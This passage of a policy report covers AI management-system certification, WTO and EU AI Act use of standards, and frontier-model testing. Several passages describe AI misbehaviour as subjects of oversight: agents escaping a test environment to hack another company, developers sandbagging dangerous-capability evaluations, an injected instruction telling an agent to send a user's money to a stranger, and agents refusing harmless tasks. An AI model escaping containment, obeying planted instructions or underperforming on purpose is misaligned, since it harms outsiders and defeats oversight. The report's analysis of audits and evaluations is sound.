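| Risk register | The model may penalise career breaks, which are more common among women |
| Impact assessment | Rejected applicants may lose a job without learning why, and employers may stop reading CVs |
| Statement of applicability | The controls it uses, and its reasons for omitting the others |
| Monitoring records | Shortlisting rates for each customer, every month |
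| Internal audit and management review | Failures that staff found, and what the managers decided |
| Corrective action record | The cause of each failure and how Brightwell fixed it |

To test the career-break risk, the engineers run the model on CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. It shortlists 200 men and 140 women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. This is below Brightwell's 80% criterion, which the company took from a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines of 1978, so the company has to act.

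The engineers remove employment gaps from the data, retrain the model and repeat the test. This time it shortlists 190 men and 160 women, a ratio of 84%. The statement of applicability includes three controls for the risk: data quality checks, testing before release, and monitoring in operation. Brightwell keeps both test reports, the monthly figures and a record of the changes to the data as evidence that it uses these controls.

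In March the ratio at one customer falls to 76%. An employee traces the fall to an update that a colleague released without running the test. Brightwell restores the previous version, tells the customer, and changes its release software so that nobody can install an untested version.

An auditor would probably pick this risk from the register and ask who approved the 80% criterion, why they approved it, and where the test report is for the version customers are using today. The auditor would also read the record of the March failure, and might ask an engineer to try installing an untested version to see whether the software blocks it.

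The auditor would also check the controls that Brightwell left out. Brightwell says it omitted the controls on responsible use of AI because only its customers use the model. That reason would be wrong if the auditor learned that Brightwell also uses the model to screen its own applicants.

Auditors work from samples, so they can miss lapses. If Brightwell had skipped one monthly check in a year and the auditor examined four months at random, the auditor would have a two in three chance of missing the gap.

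### From the company to the accreditation body

Brightwell pays a certification body for the audit, and an accreditation body examines the certifier. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes this chain for Amazon's cloud business. Schellman, an American firm, was the certifier, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and countries with a member in the forum recognise the certificate. ANAB is a subsidiary of ANSI, which runs SC 42's secretariat.

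General rules for certifiers of management systems existed long before ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO sells for CHF 159 (*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, 2025). India's accreditation body, NABCB, quotes both sets of rules in its checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

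The strictest of the new rules concern conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, whatever the service is called, or outsource the certification audit. An auditor can point out that a client's monitoring is weak but cannot recommend a particular remedy.

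Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. They also need recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging a frontier developer's safety work, although the team can bring in technical experts. An audit team leader must have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits are enough.

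The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors study the design of the client's management system and check whether the client is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff, watch them work and check records to confirm that the client follows its own policies. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. Before it is granted, the client must correct any major failures and have an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full renewal audit in the third.

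A client can tell the certifier beforehand that some information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system properly without that information, and if it cannot, the audit does not go ahead. The rule is sound, but it relies on a firm turning down a paying customer. The public would struggle to judge that decision, because the audit report goes to the client and stays confidential. Outsiders can ask the certifier only for basic facts, such as the certificate's status and scope.

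If a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the client still does not fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. The certifier can also visit the client at short notice to investigate a complaint.

### Who holds a certificate

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, claimed in an October 2026 press release, *Among the Giants* (2026), to be one of fewer than 400 in the world. It gave no source, and a newly certified company has a reason to make certification sound exclusive. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports about 1.47 million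 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and 97,000 for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. Even ten times Aventra's figure would be only about 4% of the information security total.

Several large developers are certified. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system, six months before ISO and IEC published special rules for certifiers of such systems. The announcement describes policies, testing, transparency and oversight but does not specify which activities the certificate covers. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's API, and refers customers to an online portal for the documents. The two pages do not make clear whether the certificate covers the training of new models or the company's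 internal use of them.

The AWS certificate covers a specified list of cloud services. AWS tells customers that using those services does not make them certified. In 2025 Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and IBM announced one for its Granite family of open models.

Buyers may assume these certificates cover more than the auditors checked. Aventra advertises that its certificate lets business customers skip months-long supplier reviews. A customer that skipped the review would be relying on risk criteria it had probably never seen. To limit such misunderstandings, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise labels on products or services. Brightwell could tell employers that its management system is certified, but could not call its model certified.

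### What the auditor leaves to the company

If Brightwell had set its criterion at 65%, the first version of its model would have passed, although it shortlisted 60 fewer women than men. The auditor could still have asked whether such a low criterion was consistent with the company's promise to follow employment law. But the rules for certifiers include a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor checks whether the company has a way to find out what the law requires and act on it, but does not decide whether the model discriminates.

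*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate shows that a process for dealing with AI risks has been audited, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) adds that the context, a contract or the law has to determine which risks are unacceptable. A certificate also does not show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act, because the Act regulates individual AI systems as well as the companies behind them.

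Defenders of the standard can fairly answer that no single error limit would suit every industry, and that the standard requires work some companies would otherwise skip. Without the monthly figures, Brightwell might never have noticed the failure in March. The difficulty is greatest for frontier models, because the people they might harm often have no contract with the developer and so can't reject its criteria, as a small supplier's customers can.

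The choice of scope can also leave out the most dangerous work. A developer could seek a certificate for the products it sells and exclude the laboratory that trains its next model. ISO/IEC 42006 partly guards against this by requiring the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. An auditor could use this rule to insist that the scope include the training of a model on sale. The rule would be much harder to apply to an unreleased model that only the developer's own staff use, since that model is not part of any product in the scope.

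Other proposals would add technical checks to the audit. ISO/IEC 42001 assigns no security levels, so *CEDAR-42001* (2026) keeps the auditor's finding on each requirement and attaches a separate diagnosis of how well the system is protected. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), says that a management certificate can form part of a scheme for certifying products. Such a scheme could work for Brightwell's model if somebody wrote a product standard with a limit on unequal shortlisting. A scheme for a frontier model would need accepted tests of dangerous capabilities.

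### Agents outside their test environment

Suppose a certified developer had been running the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, and its certificate's scope had included testing.

Many of the requirements would have applied. The developer should have assessed the risk that agents would escape and the harm they could do to outsiders. It should have chosen controls to contain them, monitored whether these worked, and kept logs. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares Annex A with a testing framework from Singapore, lists a control on reporting concerns, so an employee who doubted the containment should have had a way to report it. After the escape, the developer would have had to find the cause, correct it and check the correction. At the next surveillance audit, the audit team would need people who could trace a serious incident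 to the part of the management system that failed.

This could be valuable, because an auditor who found no assessment of escape would have clear grounds for recording a failure. But if the developer had estimated a 2% chance of escape and accepted it under its own criteria, it might have met every requirement and still have hacked another company. No clause sets the probability of escape at which the developer must call off the test. Hugging Face would not have had a say beforehand either, since the developer decides which outsiders' requirements to address, apart from those the law imposes.

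Another weakness is that auditors visit about once a year, and developers can release several models between visits. A certified company must tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, but a more capable model that goes through the same procedures may not count as such a change.

### Whether certification changes conduct

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but economists have examined older management system standards. The main difficulty in measuring their effects is that well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison with other companies would overstate the standard's benefits.

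Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, dealt with this by matching California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Because ISO 9001 covers quality rather than safety, this suggests that certification does little for goals outside the standard's subject.

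A standard aimed directly at safety seems to do better. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a forerunner of today's ISO standard on occupational safety. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get certified, but certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and similarly found that those certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 spent less time violating air pollution rules.

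These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AI. Factories can count injuries, and American employers and polluters face government inspectors who can fine them. Frontier developers have no similar count of near-disasters to reduce, and most countries have no inspectors for them. The evidence is probably most relevant to companies like Brightwell, whose failures show up in monthly figures and can lead to lawsuits.

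How companies pay their auditors may matter as much as the standard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

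The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned chimney emissions and waste water, which an auditor can measure, unlike much of what happens in an AI company. Still, it is the strongest evidence here because it assigned plants to the new system at random. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients but lets each client choose and pay its certifier, as the plants in Gujarat used to do. Accreditation bodies could try assigning AI certifiers at random without changing ISO/IEC 42001.

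## How trade rules and the EU AI Act give standards legal force

Brightwell, the invented company in Leeds that scores job applicants, could give up its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without breaking any law. But voluntary standards can acquire legal force. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can oblige a government to base its product rules on an international standard, even one it dislikes. The EU's AI Act gives legal protection to companies that follow certain European standards, some of which reproduce ISO and IEC texts.

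### The name on a tin of fish

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the use of product rules to keep out foreign goods. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation (a mandatory rule about a product) must use the relevant international standard "as a basis" for it if one exists or is nearly complete. The government may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for instance because of the local climate or a fundamental technological problem.

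WTO panels presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a standard and serves an objective that the agreement names, such as health, safety or national security. The agreement does not name fundamental rights. Because its list gives only examples, a government could still regulate AI to protect rights, but it could not claim the presumption on that ground.

A dispute about sardines showed how much force Article 2.4 can have. The WTO's *European Communities* (2017) describes a European regulation that, from January 1990, reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards for two UN agencies, had adopted a voluntary standard in 1978 that covered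 both. Mitsuo Matsushita's case note for Japan's trade ministry explains that this standard also kept the plain name for the European fish, but allowed the others to be sold as "X sardines", where X might be a country or a species. The name "Peruvian sardines" therefore complied with the international standard but was illegal under the European regulation.

Peru took the matter to the WTO in March 2001. The case raised the question of whether a state could challenge a trade restriction by citing a standard that the WTO had not written (InforMEA, 2002). The Europeans replied that only a few countries had approved the standard and that it was under review, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*. They also argued that a standard counts only if it was adopted by consensus.

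In September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru on the basis of the Codex standard, although that standard was not itself binding. The Appellate Body held that a standard can count even if it was not adopted by consensus, that Article 2.4 covers old regulations still in force, and that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to inform shoppers and keep competition fair, and it did. The following year the Europeans changed their regulation so that traders could sell the Peruvian fish as sardines if the label also gave its scientific name.

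### Britain's case for ISO/IEC 42001

Whether an AI standard could have the same effect depends first on who wrote it. In November 2000, WTO members agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Openness was decisive in a later dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the group behind a definition of "dolphin-safe" was not an international standardising body because new countries could join only by invitation (*United States*, 2012).

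ISO and IEC should pass this test, since a standards body from any country can apply to join. Few of SC 42's group leaders come from developing countries, but that probably would not disqualify a standard. Because the Appellate Body does not require consensus, a government might even have to use an AI standard that its own national body had voted against. European standards would fail the test, because Europe's standards bodies admit only European countries as full members. Other governments therefore have no duty under Article 2.4 to use European standards, however popular those standards become.

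Suppose Britain complained on Brightwell's behalf that the EU should accept ISO/IEC 42001 as meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. Britain would first have to show that Brightwell sells a product. If employers use the scoring model over the internet, the EU could argue that the model is a service, and the WTO's separate agreement on services has much weaker provisions on international standards. Britain would also have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 is relevant. The standard covers any organisation that develops or uses AI, whereas the Act's requirement covers companies that supply particular high-risk systems.

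Britain would find it hardest to prove that ISO/IEC 42001 is an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims. The EU would reply that it wants to protect job applicants, and that the standard lets Brightwell decide which risks to them are acceptable. Britain would probably lose. It would have a better case over a standard that defines terms or explains how to measure an error rate, because governments with different policies can use the same definitions and measurements. Marceau and Trachtman note that free trade and regulatory autonomy often conflict. WTO rules would encourage common tests and leave each government to decide what counts as a pass, which seems a sensible compromise for AI.

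Enforcement has also become less reliable since Peru won. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute procedure for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. Even when a case is settled, the loser doesn't have to pay a fine or compensate the winner's exporters. If it keeps its regulation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs.

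### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

The EU built standards into its AI Act from the start. The Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Brightwell's model is one of these, so the rules will apply to the Leeds company if it sells the model in the EU. Articles 9 to 15 require, among other things, risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to have a quality management system. The Act does not specify how to test accuracy or what level is appropriate.

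EU product laws have left such details to standards since 1985. The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are called CEN and CENELEC, and in June 2021 they created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go through the whole process for the AI Act:

| Step | Who acts | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | European Parliament and Council | Article 17 of the AI Act, 2024 |
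| Request for a standard | European Commission | First request in 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | A working group on operational aspects wrote it |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, and anyone who comments | Draft issued in October 2025 |
| Approval | National bodies | June 2026, with publication in July |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Listed in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026 |
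| Presumption of conformity | National authorities and courts | Available to providers that follow the standard |

The European Commission described its role in JTC 21 in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers. They explained the law and commented on drafts but did not write them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft using a checklist that covers, for example, whether another laboratory could reproduce the tests and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

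A harmonised standard, which is written at the Commission's request, has special legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that effect to 14 October 2026 for EN 18286. Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will have to presume that a provider that follows EN 18286 meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A provider could use another method, but would then have to show that the method satisfies the Act.

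The presumption would not stop an authority from acting if it found evidence of a violation. The fine could reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the maximum is the higher of the two. A presumption about Article 17 also does not extend to Article 10, which covers data, so Brightwell could have an exemplary quality management system and still break the law with biased training data.

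Harmonised standards can also determine who checks a system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, to the relevant requirements. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. A harmonised standard on biometrics could therefore remove the only independent check before a system goes on sale.

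### ISO and IEC texts under a European number

JTC 21 draws on international work for some of its standards. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between IEC and CENELEC, allow the international and European bodies to develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. CEN-CENELEC also adopts existing standards from SC 42. The members of CEN and CENELEC must then make the European standard a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. An expert from China or the United States can therefore help write a Polish national standard.

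Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the "home-grown" quality management standard with prEN ISO/IEC 24970, another draft for the AI Act, which covers logging and came from ISO and IEC. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. An international logging standard is a promising candidate for use in EU law because engineers in different countries can record the same events even if their governments disagree about which ones matter.

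European adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 even before CEN and CENELEC adopted it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that the standard uses a different concept of risk and that its management system has a different purpose. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes the chance that a large customer will leave. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well without noticing the risks its AI systems pose to people.

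The British standards body, BSI, compared Article 17 of the Act with existing standards in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, including the assessment a system needs before sale. BSI found this requirement in neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard, ISO 9001. Article 17 also requires procedures for designing, checking and validating each AI system. BSI describes EN 18286 as "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17's list of requirements. Brightwell could still use its existing policies and test records, but it would have to reorganise them around the model it sells and add what the Act requires, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

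EN 18286 covers how a company works, so any limits on a model's errors will have to come from other standards. Under one item on the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product and not the competence or resources of the company behind it, which is hard to apply to a quality management standard. Writing a separate standard was probably right, because the presumption of conformity would otherwise have protected companies that had done something different from what Article 17 requires. But a company selling worldwide may have to maintain two overlapping sets of documents and pay for two audits.

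### Late standards, later deadlines

Under the original Act, providers of stand-alone systems like Brightwell's would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The organisations also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, since a small group can finish faster partly because fewer people can object.

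The EU then postponed the rules. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay in the standards as one of its reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the original deadline. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives both of the new dates:

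| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as a CV scorer | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed that the rules start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by these dates at the latest. The final law has fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty. It also removes an incentive to delay the standards, since industry experts in JTC 21 could otherwise have postponed their employers' obligations by prolonging arguments over drafting. But the rules will now start even if some standards are missing.

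The remaining schedule is tight. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect about three months later. If CEN and CENELEC finished another standard at the end of 2026 and the Commission also took about three months, companies would have about eight months to apply it before December 2027. The Commission may well take longer over standards on accuracy or bias, because they raise harder questions than a standard on paperwork.

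artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41* lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and no suitable one can already be in the Official Journal or due there soon. It can then do so if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. Following a common specification also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow one must show that its own solution is at least as good, so common specifications are closer to compulsory than harmonised standards.

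In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write any common specifications. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, because officials writing a common specification would need the same engineers who are already in JTC 21.

### Women over 50

Critics object that private committees are deciding questions about people's rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who was writing the rules.

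A choice about testing can look purely technical and still affect people's rights. Brightwell's retrained model met the company's 80% criterion, shortlisting 190 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women. Suppose that 200 of the women were over 50 and that the model shortlisted only 8 of them, or 4%. It must then have shortlisted 152 of the 800 younger women, or 19%, the same rate as for men and almost five times the rate for older women. Companies would miss this disparity if a standard required them only to compare men with women. They would find it if they also had to compare applicants by age and sex together, but that would require larger samples and cost more. The people who decide which comparisons a standard requires therefore also decide how much protection older women get.

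JTC 21 makes such choices largely in private. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) states that all ongoing projects are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of one working group and the experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it did not have them. On the committee's online platform, the Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert. It therefore had no record of the experts' employers when it assessed their text.

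The balance of interests is hard to establish for the same reason. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the results are on a password-protected platform, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group that wrote it. These organisations may have had considerable influence, but outsiders cannot tell without minutes.

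### A law for €149.80

People who want to read EN 18286 usually have to buy it. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), sells the German edition from €149.80. That price would deter most rejected applicants who wanted to know what the company should have done.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has limited this practice. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about defective building stone, it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toy safety and nickel testing. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

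The ruling gave people a second way to get a copy of a harmonised standard, by requesting it from the Commission. It did not require the standards bodies to stop charging or settle who holds copyright in a standard that has become part of the law. According to the Commission, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law when it appears in the Official Journal. So since October 2026, a rejected applicant should be able to request EN 18286 for free while DIN still sells it, although publishing it online for everyone would be simpler.

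Free access could hurt ISO and IEC financially, because they depend heavily on sales and many European standards reproduce their texts. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over its decision to release some of these standards. Their argument is worth considering, since their secretariats need funding, but governments could pay for the small share of standards that support laws.

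The 2024 ruling also doesn't help anyone who wants to influence a standard while it is being written. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it must refuse to release drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The claim of commercial harm is more convincing for a draft, which the standards bodies hope to sell, than for a list of the experts' employers, which has no obvious market.

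Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made non-binding suggestions for how to do so.

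### The power to refuse a standard

Defenders of the system reply that members of parliament cannot write test methods. A test of face recognition, for example, has to specify how many faces to use, how to vary the lighting and how to count mistakes, and these details need revising as the technology changes. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, so amending it for every new kind of test would be too slow. The Commission also argues that companies should help write the standards because they have much of the expertise and will be the main users.

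Elected and public bodies keep several controls. The Commission can decline to cite a standard, or cite only part of it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not satisfy the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission has used its control, turning down ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 although dozens of national bodies had approved it and several large AI developers held certificates.

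However, the Commission cannot change the technical content of a standard that satisfies the Act. It might consider a bias test weak and still struggle to show that the test falls short of a law that asks only for "appropriate" measures. Each refusal also prolongs the period in which companies have no standard to follow, and the Commission has already had to ask for one postponement. The Commission would find it hard to reject a text on bias in October 2027, two months before the rules apply.

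The critics' objection to secrecy is therefore stronger than their objection to control. The EU would lose little by publishing who the experts work for. It could also use the Act itself or the request for a standard to settle the choices that most affect rights, such as which groups a bias test must compare. JTC 21 could then concentrate on technical details such as sample sizes and lighting.

### Colorado and Australia

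Some governments refer to ISO/IEC standards without rewriting them. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk AI to have a reasonable programme for managing its risks. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and a NIST framework among the benchmarks for judging what is reasonable. A company that met the law's requirements could also be presumed to have taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law. Using an existing standard is quicker than writing a new one, but it means relying on the ISO/IEC 42001 risk criteria that the European Commission would not accept.

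Australia drew on ISO/IEC 42001 for its 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which includes advice for organisations that buy AI. A hospital could use this advice to require testing and record-keeping in its contract with a supplier. But a patient harmed by the AI system would normally have no rights under that contract.

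## Standards for testing the most capable models

The calls for an international AI regulator depend on agreed tests of whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. ISO and IEC have not yet published such a test, and a law cannot refer to a standard that has not been written. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies promised in Paris to work on these tests.

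### What the Paris signatories promised

The signatories of the Paris Declaration will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standardised format. They also promise to comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to share information about serious incidents.

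Developers also promised to have a way of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is probably the strongest part of the text, because it covers unreleased models, which the Council of Europe's treaty mostly exempts. It doesn't cover copies of open models that other people have downloaded, since the developer no longer controls them.

The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what each country's authorities require. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the federal government has preferred voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. Developers will also support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"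 and in line with existing practices. A company that now gives evaluators a few days with a finished model could argue that it already does enough.

The declaration prioritizes risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But it doesn't define a frontier model, say how much capability is too much, name anyone to write the framework or set a deadline. It also leaves open whether the signatories need a mechanism for cooperating on incidents. The French group CeSIA said the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

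The governments' pages differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and the Canadian one also has Sakana AI. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not.

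The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign either.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a government wants to stop the release of any model that can break into ordinary company networks without help. A standard describes 50 practice networks, and the government sets the limit at 25 break-ins. The evaluators still have to decide how many attempts the model gets at each network. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a model that gets one attempt per network will break into about 10 networks, well under the limit. With ten attempts per network, the same model's chance of breaking into each one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so it will break into about 45, far over the limit.

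Ten attempts would be the better choice here, because real hackers can usually try again, but the developer might prefer one attempt. Companies normally look for settings that raise their benchmark scores, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, a company that wants to release its model benefits from a low score. It could lower its score by writing a poor prompt, withholding a useful tool or stopping the model early. A standard would have to specify these settings or require evaluators to search for the ones that bring out the model's full ability.

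Even a very good standard would leave some decisions to governments:

| Rule | What a standard can specify | What a government has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Tasks, tools, number of attempts and method of scoring | Who must run the test, and who may check it |
| Capability threshold | How to calculate the score and its margin of error | Which score is too dangerous, and what happens then |
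| Incident report | Categories of incident and the facts to include | Who must report, how soon, and the penalty for silence |

### What happened when institutes compared results

Governments have some experience running the same test in different places. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

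For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. NIST reported that their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although maths problems have one right answer and the test should have been easy to standardise. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to read them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that after they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

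The third exercise covered agents, which are much harder to test. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money could be sent.

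The better of the two agents passed at most 57% of the tasks in any language, and the other at most 35%. Pass rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had reached about 99%, but that exercise used different models and covered different topics. The pass rate also reflects both safety and competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task outright, and in some tasks it failed if it could not work the tools, so a regulator could not treat 35% as the share of safe behaviour.

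Two other models also graded the agents' work, and they disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. A standard that allowed automatic grading would make testing cheaper, but it could let some dangerous agents pass.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand, which used two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. Evaluators tried two open models, which they called E and F, and then changed one setting at a time:

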